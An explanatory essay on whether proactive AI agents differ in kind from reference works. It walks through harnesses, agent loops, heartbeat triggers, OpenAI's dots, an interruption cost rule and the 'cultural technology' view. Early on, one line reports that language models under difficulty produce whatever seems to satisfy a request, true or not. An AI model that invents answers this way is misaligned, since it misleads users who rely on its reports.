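# Does an AI agent that acts unprompted differ in kind from an encyclopaedia?

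## What separates an encyclopaedia, a chatbot and an agent?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and produces a continuation. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, on an enormous body of writing. Most people first met language models as chatbots, which answer when someone types a message. Software companies have since used the same models to build AI agents, which can search files, send email and run other programs, and can work on one task for hours. Some agents also contact their users without waiting for a message.

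An encyclopaedia has no goals and does nothing until a reader opens it, but a language model inside the right software may start work unprompted, and that work may look very much like the pursuit of a goal. People disagree about whether this makes an agent a different kind of thing from a reference work. On one view, language models are the next generation of search, a new way to find what other people have written, and so they are successors to the library catalogue and the encyclopaedia. Judging whether the difference matters depends on knowing roughly how these systems work and what "a different kind" means.

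### One request, four systems

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm wants to know whether a customer has paid invoice 1047, for £840.

A printed encyclopaedia may have an article on invoices, but it has nothing on invoice 1047, and the reader does all the work of applying the article to that invoice. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that a program that uses books might credit them with "a passive form of knowledge".

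A search engine takes a few words and returns a ranked list of matching documents. If it covers the firm's own files, it may bring up the invoice and a bank statement. The bookkeeper still has to open both and compare them.

A chatbot replies in sentences. With no access to the firm's bank account, the best it can offer is an explanation of how to check. It may also invent an answer: language models in difficulty tend to produce whatever seems to satisfy the request, true or not, according to de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*. If the bookkeeper pastes in the bank statement, the chatbot can look for the payment there. (Many commercial chatbots now come with web search and other tools, so this bare version is a simplification.)

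The fourth system contains the same language model, but a layer of software connects it to the firm's mail and accounts. Engineers call that layer a harness, and the whole system may be called a harnessed model. The bookkeeper asks one question and doesn't specify any of the steps that follow. The system looks up the invoice and lists recent payments. None includes the number 1047, so it searches again by amount and finds £840 from an unfamiliar company. It then searches the mail and finds that this company owns the customer. It reports that the money arrived on the 14th.

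### The model as a function

The model's own part in this is narrow. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it as a function:

f(p) → a

Here p is the prompt, meaning all the input text, and a is the answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps from p to a in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. A model call is one such run from prompt to answer.

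Nothing carries over from one call to the next. The weights don't change, and no computation on the bookkeeper's question happens between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* tells programmers who use the company's models to do this. If the bookkeeper follows up with "and the one before that?", the model can interpret the question only because invoice 1047 is also in the prompt.

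Before the user's message in the prompt, Codex inserts general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, permission rules and the name of the current folder. Each item has a label for its source, which affects its priority. System instructions rank above the application developer's, which rank above the user's.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Long tasks fill it quickly. If every call adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the thirtieth call carries 30,000 tokens, and the thirty calls send 465,000 in total. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Codex limits the computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt.

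### Tool calls, memory and the loop

A language model outputs only text, so to look something up in a bank account it has to write a request in a format that other software recognises, known as a tool call. In the invoice case, the model might output the name of a tool, "list_payments", with an amount and a range of dates. The harness reads this request, queries the accounts and adds the result to the prompt for the next call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

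Repeating this gives the agent loop. In outline:

```
context = instructions + tool list + stored notes + request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a tool call:
        result = run_tool(output)
        context = context + output + result
        if context is nearly full:
            context = summary of context
    else:
        deliver output and stop
```

Working harnesses follow this plan quite closely. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents one in its appendix. After a set-up phase, the harness builds the context, calls the model, routes the output, collects the tool's result and checks for overflow. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call. In Codex, the closing message may also be a question to the user.

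The summary step is needed because the context window is limited. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to shorten the record. The harness now does this automatically once the token count passes a set limit, and the shortened version replaces the original in later calls. The model can no longer use anything the summary leaves out unless the harness has stored it elsewhere.

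That somewhere else is stored memory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable logs and small databases as its usual forms. After settling the invoice question, the harness might save a note that this customer pays through its parent company. A month later it puts the note into the prompt of a new session, and the model's first search goes to the right name. The model's weights are the same, but the system behaves differently because its input is different. *Notes* defines a harness by this one job, giving the model the context it needs at each step and nothing misleading.

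A chatbot is also a special case of the loop. With no tools and only one model call, the program takes a message, returns a reply and stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise treats a lone model call as a "degenerate" agent call. De Macedo instead classifies a system without a loop as a generator, not an agent.

The request on the first line of the pseudocode can come from a person, a timer or an incoming email.

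### Which parts are learned

The call to the model is the only line of the loop that certainly involves anything learned, though the summary usually takes another model call. The rest is ordinary code that a programmer wrote and can read line by line. Anthropic draws the same boundary for its own programming agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. De Macedo points out that building a harness does not require retraining the model, and that a good harness can work with several models.

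The model supplies some of the agency as well as the text, so the same harness around a weak model produces a poor agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the competence of current agents to the way companies now train the models. In one technique, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and its weights are adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. When an agent searches the payments by invoice number, finds nothing and tries again by amount, that habit comes largely from the weights, although the harness's code makes the second search possible.

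There is less agreement on how far a harness should rely on the model's outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model, and the harness accepts its outputs without question. De Macedo's definition requires a loop, tools, context management and at least one check or limit that does not depend on the model following instructions. Before anyone sees the draft reply about the invoice, such a check might confirm that the payment it mentions exists in the bank's records. Requiring this kind of check is good engineering, but it seems odd to make it part of the definition, since a harness without one still turns text into actions, even if it is carelessly designed.

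Usage of the terms also varies. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the tools and memory around it a "scaffold". Others use the two words interchangeably. One researcher's failure to get a single explanation from colleagues at a 2026 conference prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. The simplest usage is the broad one, in which the harness is everything except the model.

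### Two tests for a difference in kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler spent years on whether human beings differ from other animals in kind or only in degree, and his definitions apply well here. In *Intellect*, a reissued chapter, Adler (2020) writes that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, as one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none.

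The definition alone is too easy to satisfy. A single property is enough, so a book with an index would differ in kind from a book without one. Two further tests are stricter.

The first is whether the series of intermediate cases has a gap. A real difference in kind rules out intermediates, which are always possible between things that differ in degree. The chemical elements are the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) uses chlorine and argon. A chlorine nucleus has seventeen protons and an argon nucleus eighteen, and no nucleus can have a number in between.

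Whether two things differ in kind depends on whether intermediates between them are possible, not on whether any exist. Adler (1966), in *The continuity of nature, part 1*, gives the example of a spectrum of visible light with some bands blacked out. The remaining colours look like separate kinds, but removing the black bands restores the continuum. He reads Darwin's account of species the same way: species look distinct because the varieties between them died out. The size of a difference doesn't settle the question either. Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was very great, but still one of degree.

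A sharp definition of "agent" does not show that there is a gap, since people can draw a line anywhere on a continuum. Nor does every philosopher accept the test. John Dupré holds that there are many legitimate ways to sort the world into kinds and that real kinds may shade into one another. The question is harder for artefacts, because their categories often reflect what people want from them. The Stanford entry gives "cars manufactured in Germany" as a grouping that is neither arbitrary nor natural.

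The second test is whether explaining the system's behaviour requires a new vocabulary, such as "goal", "belief" and "choice". McCarthy argued that applying such words to a machine is legitimate when they express the same information about it as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's case for describing a program in terms of beliefs and goals holds even when an engineer has its complete code. The engineer usually cannot observe the program's exact state at a given moment, and a full simulation may be far too slow. Describing its beliefs and goals can still help the engineer predict what it will do or locate a fault. For example, if a heating controller overheats a room because its sensor sits in a draught, a repairer told that "it believes the room is cold" would know where to look.

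The heating example also shows how little McCarthy required before crediting something with beliefs, since he was willing to do so for thermostats. Anyone can describe a thermostat completely in terms of temperatures and a switch, so mental words are just a convenience there. "Needs" has to mean something stronger, that without the new words we would miss regularities in the behaviour. The physicist Philip Anderson made a claim of that strength about the sciences in *More is different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the laws of fundamental physics, but held that at each level of complexity "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". McCarthy was more cautious, and thought mental words were perhaps never logically required, even for people.

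Neither version of this test requires an agent to have an inner life. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that people would associate its outputs with planning if a human had produced them, whether or not anything in the machine resembles human thought.

The two tests can give different results for the same pair. Ice and liquid water need different vocabularies, since ice is rigid and can crack while water flows, yet Adler traces the contrast to differences of degree in the motion of the same molecules. He calls a difference in kind "superficial" if a difference of degree underlies it, and "radical" if none does. Chlorine and argon are the reverse case, because there is a gap between them but the same chemical vocabulary describes both.

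## How does a language model come to act without being asked?

A language model does nothing between calls, so when an agent messages someone first, something other than that person's message must have started the call. Engineers call this a trigger. An ordinary chatbot's only trigger is the user pressing "send". An always-on assistant, a harnessed model that runs in the background and can contact its user first, has several more.

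In September 2024, a Reddit user posted a conversation that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had apparently opened by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had fixed the fault. It said the model had been responding to messages that had not sent properly and had arrived blank, sometimes with a generic greeting and sometimes with a detail from ChatGPT's stored memory. A model can only produce a continuation when it is called, so it produced one even though the call contained no question.

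Always-on assistants make such calls deliberately, and the prompt contains something more useful than a blank.

### What can start a call

The simplest trigger is a timer. A bookkeeper might write "list the unpaid invoices" and set it for nine every Monday. At nine, ordinary code sends those words to the model as if the bookkeeper had just typed them. ChatGPT has had scheduled tasks like this for some time, and some of them send nothing on most runs. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, ChatGPT's research tasks search the web and the user's connected apps and send an alert only when something has changed.

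An event in another program can also start a call. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations, added in September 2026, that begin when something changes in a connected app. The user specifies what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do with a match, such as prepare a summary whenever new information arrives in a particular channel. The other app sends a notice, and the harness puts it into a prompt. No one has to be at a keyboard when this happens, but someone chose the channel and wrote the instruction beforehand.

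A third kind of trigger comes from the model's own output. If the model has a scheduling tool, it can output a tool call with a time and some text. Suppose the bookkeeper asks about invoice 1052, which is due on Friday. The model answers that the money hasn't arrived, and also schedules "check again whether 1052 is paid" for Friday afternoon. On Friday the harness reads the entry and calls the model with that text. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI launched in July 2026, schedules its own tasks this way, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

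The last trigger is the agent loop itself. Every tool result leads to another call to the model, so a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. A harness can also call the model again after it has produced a final answer, with an added line such as "continue with the next item". The work then stops only when the code reaches a limit or a person steps in.

These cases differ in who or what writes the request and determines when the model acts on it. With the Monday timer, the bookkeeper wrote the request and set the time in advance. With an incoming email, a stranger may determine the time and write much of the text. With the Friday follow-up, the model's output supplied both the request and the time, though a person's question about invoice 1052 had led to that output. The model can also write the request while the user decides when to send it. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a Codex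 feature that suggests the user's next message. Pressing Tab copies the suggestion into the message box, and nothing happens until the user sends it.

### The heartbeat in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can run on their own computers, has a simple trigger for unprompted action, a timer called the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness runs one turn of the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. The turn runs in the main session, so the model receives the recent conversation along with the timer's prompt. The owner can add a short checklist in a text file named HEARTBEAT.md.

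Most of the time nothing will need the owner's attention, and a message every half-hour to report that would be unbearable. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a planning document from January, deals with this by agreeing a code word with the model. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply exactly "HEARTBEAT_OK", and the harness then throws the reply away. In outline:

```
every 30 minutes:
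    context = conversation + checklist + heartbeat prompt
    output = agent_loop(context)
    if output starts or ends with "HEARTBEAT_OK":
        remove "HEARTBEAT_OK" from output
        if 30 characters or fewer remain:
            discard output and wait for the next beat
    deliver output
```

The 30-character allowance lets a model add a few polite words to the code word. If the code word turns up in the middle of a longer reply, the harness treats the reply as a message. The current version also has a setting for where messages go, which defaults to "none", so an owner who wants to receive them has to pick a destination.

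*HEARTBEAT.md Example*, an ordinary sample checklist shared by the user digitalknk, has the agent look for urgent unread messages every 30 minutes, review background tasks every hour, and scan the next day's calendar every two hours for meetings that need preparation. The harness gives the model only the items that are due, so the model might get all three at ten o'clock and only the first at half past ten.

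Someone who receives one message from this agent in the middle of the afternoon sees it speak up once that day. In fact the harness has called the model at least 48 times and discarded nearly every reply. If the conversation in the prompt is 30,000 tokens long, those 48 calls send 1.44 million tokens, before counting any tool calls. (Reusing earlier computation makes this cheaper than it sounds, as it does in Codex.)

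Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, has a similar feature, and its documentation is more explicit about the form in which the prompt reaches the model. *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives the example of an instruction to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. The harness inserts the instruction as a plain message labelled as the user's, but only when the interval has passed and the session is idle. The heartbeat continues the existing session, whereas Hermes's ordinary scheduled jobs each start a fresh one with no memory of the discussion.

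So the model does literally receive a request every time, and in Hermes the request even has the same label as a typed message, but no person is making it at that moment. Whether a reply to a timer can count as initiative depends on how the word is defined, though the timer does not determine the reply. The same heartbeat prompt can lead to a discarded code word at 10:00 and a warning about a missed payment at 10:30.

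### A forgotten invoice

OpenAI's dots are always-on agents inside ChatGPT. The company's launch page, *Introducing dots* (September 2026), presents them as agents that can work on their own while the user stays in control. In one of its examples, an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed the omission, "prepared the invoice, and sent it after his approval" (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Reynar's company sells a rival product, but the quoted words are OpenAI's.

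That description is very short, so the table below fills in the steps, based on what OpenAI has published about dots and on how harnesses generally work.

| Step | Code | Model | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Stores the logins and permissions | Nothing | Connects apps and defines what the dot may do alone |
| Starting | Begins a model call | Nothing | Nothing |
| Searching | Runs read-only tools and returns the results | Chooses what to open next | Nothing new, but the messages and files are his |
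| Finding the gap | Nothing | Outputs that a job has no invoice | Nothing |
| Drafting | Saves the document | Writes the invoice | Nothing |
| Approving | Holds the invoice back and shows the request | Words the request | Checks the invoice and agrees |
| Sending | Sends it | Outputs the tool call | Nothing |

OpenAI calls the background search "proactive research". While the user is away, the harness lets the model read the connected apps through read-only tools. The example leaves out what started the search, which could have been a timer or an event such as a new email from the publication, but the rest of the table would be the same either way.

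The model matters most in the row on finding the gap. Accounting software could do something similar with a fixed rule that lists every job marked "delivered" that has no invoice number. But somebody would have to think of the rule, and the jobs would have to be in a table with a "delivered" column. A freelancer's agreement with an editor is more likely to be spread over a few emails, one of which mentions a fee in passing. The model has to connect those emails with the absence of an invoice elsewhere, and presumably no programmer at OpenAI wrote code about publications. OpenAI set the general aim by building a system that looks for ways to help, but the particular finding came from the model's output.

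Besides giving approval, the user had connected the relevant apps, without which the dot could not have found anything. OpenAI also asks each new user to set a goal for the dot and decide which actions it may take without checking first. The approval step also depends on the harness. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. If code enforces this, for example by locking the sending tool until the user agrees, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. If it is only an instruction in the prompt, the limit holds as long as the model follows it.

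OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives another example with the same structure. A television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot finds the new price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### When is it worth interrupting?

An assistant that can speak at any time needs a way to decide when to keep quiet. The usual answer is to weigh the value of acting against the disruption of interrupting. This approach comes from a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, on mixed-initiative interfaces, meaning programs in which either the user or the software can make the next move. His test case was LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a paper on agents in group chats, traces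 the present question back to Horvitz's work.

An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, organises the field around the same rule: an assistant should act if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting.

A simple version takes three quantities. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, B the benefit if they do, and C the cost if they don't. Staying silent counts as zero. Speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

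pB − (1 − p)C

Speaking is worthwhile when this is greater than zero:

pB > (1 − p)C

pB + pC > C

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a useful warning about a calendar clash saves the user 30 minutes, and an unwanted one wastes 2. The assistant should then speak if the chance that the warning is useful exceeds 2/(30 + 2), or about 6%, even though the warning will often be unwanted. For a tip that would save only 3 minutes, the threshold is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. The threshold also depends on the user's situation. If the user is giving a talk and a buzzing phone is as bad as wasting 20 minutes, the threshold for the calendar warning also rises to 40%.

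Only the ratio of B to C matters, so we can count in either minutes or pounds. B must include any harm that staying silent would have caused. A warning that prevents a missed flight is worth the price of the flight, minus whatever the user could have recovered anyway.

Interrupting a group takes up more time than interrupting one person because, as *When Should AI Chime In?* points out, a message in a group chat draws several people's attention at once. If the calendar warning goes to five people and wastes 2 minutes for each, C is 10 and the threshold rises from 6% to 25%, assuming that only one of them would have benefited.

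The assistant could also ask before sending the invoice. Suppose a correct invoice saves the tester 20 minutes and a wrong one takes 120 minutes to put right. If p is the probability that the invoice is correct, sending it without asking is better than saying nothing only when p is above 120/140, or about 86%. If the tester takes 1 minute to read a request for approval and always judges it correctly, asking saves an expected 20p − 1 minutes. This is better than saying nothing when p is above 5%, and better than sending directly when 1 is less than 120(1 − p), or p is below about 99.2%. Between those two limits, the assistant should prepare the invoice and ask. Horvitz's paper also had a middle option, in which the program asks the user before acting.

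The assumption about the 1 minute is weak. Thirty requests a day would take half an hour, and each would offer less protection, because someone who has approved the first twenty-nine may not read the thirtieth.

Designers can also lower C by making the interruption gentler. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for meetings that either spoke up directly or first "raised a hand" and waited for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised a hand, and their rating for not interrupting others was 3.83 and 4.57. They rated the timing about equally appropriate in both, and preferred hand-raising when they had to choose. But hand-raising always came second, so participants may simply have been getting used to the agent.

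The hard part in practice is estimating p, B and C. OpenClaw's heartbeat doesn't calculate them. Its instructions are in ordinary words, such as "alert only if action is needed", and any weighing happens inside the model call. Some research systems have a separate gate that decides whether the agent should speak, and several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) score such decisions turn by turn as "speak" or "silent". *When Should AI Chime In?* objects that these benchmarks usually allow only one correct moment, often in conversations that are partly or wholly artificial. Its benchmark, PITCH, keeps the content of the contribution fixed and compares the timing of that contribution with the judgments of the people in the chat.

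An also finds a gap in the history. From 1999 to 2017, researchers analysed the drawbacks of interrupting people fairly rigorously, but no program of the time could do much once it had interrupted. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do a great deal, but their developers have rediscovered only some of the drawbacks at a time. One project accounts for false alarms, another for mental load, another for rudeness and another for computing power, and nobody has combined them. The two groups hardly cite each other.

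An's larger worry is measurement. Health apps can already learn when to send a prompt, because their developers randomise the timing and check it against a validated outcome. If reminders to walk go out at random times, for example, developers can use step counts to see which times worked. A general assistant has no such outcome. A user who ignores an alert may have found it useless, or may have read it and been glad to know. Without an agreed measure, developers can't reliably train a model to interrupt at the right moments, and a company can't easily prove that its assistant has good timing. An proposes a benchmark design with an explicit cost term, and has so far tested its scoring on 131.5 hours of seeded labels to check that it can tell good policies from bad ones.

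### Always-on assistants in late 2026

OpenAI moved towards unprompted messages in stages. In September 2025 it released a preview of Pulse, a feature in which ChatGPT did research on its own and presented the results as cards. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that Pulse drew on past chats, feedback and any connected email or calendar, and observed that such a feature encourages people to hand over more private data. The cards waited in the app and were easy to ignore, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that some might be out of date, such as tips for a project the user had already finished.

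Dots followed on September 29, 2026. Each runs on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and has its own cloud computer, so it can work while the user's laptop is closed. At first only people on the more expensive plans could have one, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. On October 28, OpenAI began to let dots text their owners, including with updates nobody had requested. A text is harder to ignore than a card, so by the rule above it should have a higher probability of being wanted before it is sent.

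Computing power was one reason for the slow start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that dots use a lot of it and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. An assistant that looks for things to do has to call the model even when it finds nothing, while a chatbot calls it only to answer a user. OpenAI said that by December 2 it had made its models efficient enough to include dots in the cheaper Plus plan worldwide at no extra charge. It also opened dots to the European countries it had left out.

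*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have email addresses, so a user could also trigger one by copying it in on a message. The same article describes a dot that monitors an internet bill for price rises because its owner gave it that standing assignment. OpenAI lists a nearly identical case under ways to help "before you ask". Both accounts can be true, since an owner may set a general task months before the alert, but they give rather different impressions of how much the dot came up with itself.

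Google also has an agent, Gemini Spark, and Meta's agent, Muse, became very popular after the company's conference in September 2026, according to *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026). Muse is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to a report by the technology newsletter Platformer, summarised in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This complicates the interruption rule, which assumes that B and C are the user's, because a company that earns money from purchases gains from an alert about a sale even when the user would rather not have had it. This incentive isn't evidence of how Muse actually behaves.

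The first accounts from testers are mixed. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes Shipper's few days with a dot named Boo before the launch. While he was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned him that the new time clashed with an unread meeting request in Slack, a workplace messaging app. This is almost exactly the calendar case, because the benefit is large, a false alarm would do little harm, and no one had asked. But he also had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages", and Boo often couldn't connect to the browser in the app. He advised most people to wait a week or two, though he was turning to Boo more often than he was starting new Codex conversations.

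Casey Newton of Platformer had a better experience. His dot turned down a radio interview that conflicted with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking city websites and budget documents. It is unclear from the summary of his report which of these he had requested. Voorhees (2026) likewise reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that he used his dot more and more in the days after setting it up.

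All three are technology writers who tried a new product for a few days, so their reports are better evidence of what dots can do than of how often they do it well. Useful warnings make good anecdotes, but judging a dot's timing would also require counting the unwanted alerts and the times it should have alerted the user but didn't.

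## What does it mean to call language models the next generation of search?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all sell their always-on assistants as agents. Some scholars think "agent" is the wrong word even for the language model inside such an assistant. They hold the search view, which groups language models with library catalogues and web search engines. The best-known statement of this view appeared in *Science* in March 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI launched dots.

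That paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), argues that debates about large models as intelligent agents rest on a basic mistake. It calls the models a cultural technology, a term that co-author Cosma Shalizi defines in an accompanying essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025). People pass every technology on to one another, but a cultural technology changes how they pass things on, as writing, print and sound recording did.

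"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers whom AI companies pay to rate their models' outputs.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Computational Hermeneutics* that AI researchers increasingly accept as orthodoxy the idea that language models transmit culture. This is only half of the search view, which also holds that the models are not agents. Someone could accept the first claim without accepting the second, since schoolteachers pass on culture and are also agents.

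### How prompting resembles searching

In an online notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi writes that prompting a model is "something like" searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from the text that follows them.

Suppose the prompt ends with "please find attached the", and a clerk searches everything on the web and finds 100 passages with similar wording. The next word is "invoice" in 60 of them, "report" in 30 and "photos" in 10. The clerk picks one of the 100 at random, adds its next word to the prompt, and searches again with the longer text. After a few hundred rounds, the clerk has written a whole letter.

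In mathematical terms, the clerk is drawing from a conditional distribution:

P(next word | text so far)

Changing the text after the bar changes the probabilities. Statisticians call this conditioning, and Shalizi describes prompting as exactly that.

He says "something like" because a language model has no library to search. Its weights are far too small to store all the text it was trained on, so it generates new text from a compressed statistical summary. It also has to use this summary to respond to prompts that match nothing in the training text. No web page discusses whether a particular customer has paid invoice 1047, but plenty of pages discuss unpaid invoices, and the model treats these as similar enough to draw on.

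A catalogue with no entry for a book returns nothing, but a language model still returns whatever would be likely in similar contexts, which may be false. Shalizi points out in his notebook that the model does the same thing when it invents an answer as when it gets one right.

### More than a catalogue

"Search" slightly understates the view, because its defenders think a language model does more than find things. Farrell and colleagues say it also reorganises and reconstructs information, and they compare it to a market for this reason. A grain merchant doesn't need to know the weather in every county, because the price already reflects its effect on the harvest. The price leaves out nearly all the detail, but traders can use it in ways they couldn't use a million separate reports.

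In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call such a summary a coarse-graining. One of their examples is the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade, which sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The grades made a national market possible, but they let the owners of grain elevators mix poor wheat with just enough good wheat to sell it at a higher price. In their account, language models are coarse-grainings of enormous bodies of text, and companies then adjust the models to sound natural and carry out more complex tasks.

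Farrell and Shalizi think systems built on language models can go a remarkable way towards connecting scattered information. For example, papers in a filing cabinet in Nebraska might become valuable when someone combines them with statistics from Florida and national data from near Washington. The freelancer's forgotten invoice is a smaller case, since the evidence for it was probably spread over several emails. Finding the gap was impressive, but defenders of the search view already allow for such results.

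Farrell and colleagues also see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do what intelligent agents do, given that human brains manage it. Such an agent would perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence came in, and come up with new goals. In 2025 they thought that every AI system was very far from this, and that making language models larger would not bring the models closer.

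So the search view is a claim about one type of system, and it might not apply to a different type. Language models can still be important under this view. Print was also a cultural technology, and Farrell and colleagues say it played an important part in the French Revolution.

Farrell and Shalizi also predict that all statistical models trained to do well on average will be weak on anything genuinely new, because such models give up some accuracy in rare cases. New mathematical results from AI systems are an obvious test of this prediction.

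### Content, process and purpose

The search view combines three claims, which need separate arguments.

The claim about content is that whatever a model outputs derives from what people wrote. Direct support comes from influence functions, a technique that lets researchers with access to a model and its training text estimate which documents contributed most to a given output.

The process claim is that the model produces output by sampling from a distribution of text it learned from those documents. Farrell and colleagues write that large models "simply sample and generate text and images".

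The claim about purpose is that the model has no goals. Shalizi says that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does.

The claim that language models have no purpose doesn't follow from the claims that they borrow their content and sample their output. A solicitor may assemble a letter entirely from standard clauses and still want to win the case. A poker player who wants to win might sample from a distribution too, by secretly rolling a die to decide when to bluff, because an opponent can't predict the roll.

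The comparison with a thermostat sets a very low standard. A thermostat detects the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a setting. Shalizi's other example is the lac operon, a genetic switch in bacteria that turns on the production of lactose-digesting enzymes when lactose is present. Neither has anything like a mind, but both detect a condition and respond to it usefully.

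It is hard to find anything similar in a language model that produces one answer to one prompt. Shalizi jokes in a footnote that its single goal might be to forget the prompt entirely. If the model ran forever, the prompt would drop out of its context window, and the text would drift towards the model's long-run average. He adds that such a goal "is not what people have in mind".

### Telling a model to be an agent

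One objection is that people do give these models goals. A harness might begin its prompt by describing a diligent assistant who looks after the firm's accounts, then add the bookkeeper's request. The model's output then looks like the work of such an assistant.

Shalizi replies that this is only more conditioning. The prompt describes an agent, so the model writes what would plausibly come next in a document that began that way. He argues that producing such text is different from being an agent. A detective novel can contain the sentence "I shall search the house tonight" without having any intention of searching a house.

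The reply is correct about prompts. If a programmer adds "you are extremely determined" to the prompt, the weights stay the same and only the text after the bar in the formula changes. It would be strange if those four words created a determined agent.

It works less well once the output has effects. In the novel, the author has already decided what the detective will find. When a model outputs a request to list payments, the bank's records determine what comes back, and the next output depends on that result. When the search by invoice number finds nothing, the system searches by amount. Each model call is still conditioning, because the bank's response is just more text in the prompt. But the whole loop, like a thermostat, registers how far it is from a result and acts to get closer.

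Shalizi could accept this and still deny that the model has a goal. A thermostat contains a thermometer, but nobody thinks the thermometer wants the room to be warm. His denial is about language models, so it leaves open whether a larger system that contains one has a goal.

### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) test the content claim in a different way. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, they ask how a cultural technology could produce meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. The first half of their paper defends the search view on this point.

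The argument starts from the difference between basic and derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning because it refers to the poet the biographer is thinking of. Only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. The same word in the thousandth printed copy has derivative meaning, because it refers to the poet through a chain of causes that leads back to the biographer. Nobody has to supervise this chain, so if a page falls out of the book and into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare. If language models are not agents, all the meaning in their output must be derivative.

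Copying can't fully explain what language models do, since they also produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach these sentences by first considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from a library. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program ever printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it would do so by chance, like wind making marks in sand, and they don't think the whole string would mean anything.

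Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it with another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and probably new but still meaningful. The difference is that this program reliably preserves the structure of a human sentence. Grammar alone isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. A language model, they suggest, preserves intelligibility. It produces sensible text because it was trained on sensible text, and it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. New sentences therefore don't undermine the content claim.

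New names are more difficult. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them. It came up with "Marion Starlight", born in the eighteenth century, who wrote a pamphlet in support of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but presumably no one had ever called him that, so no chain of copying connects the name to him.

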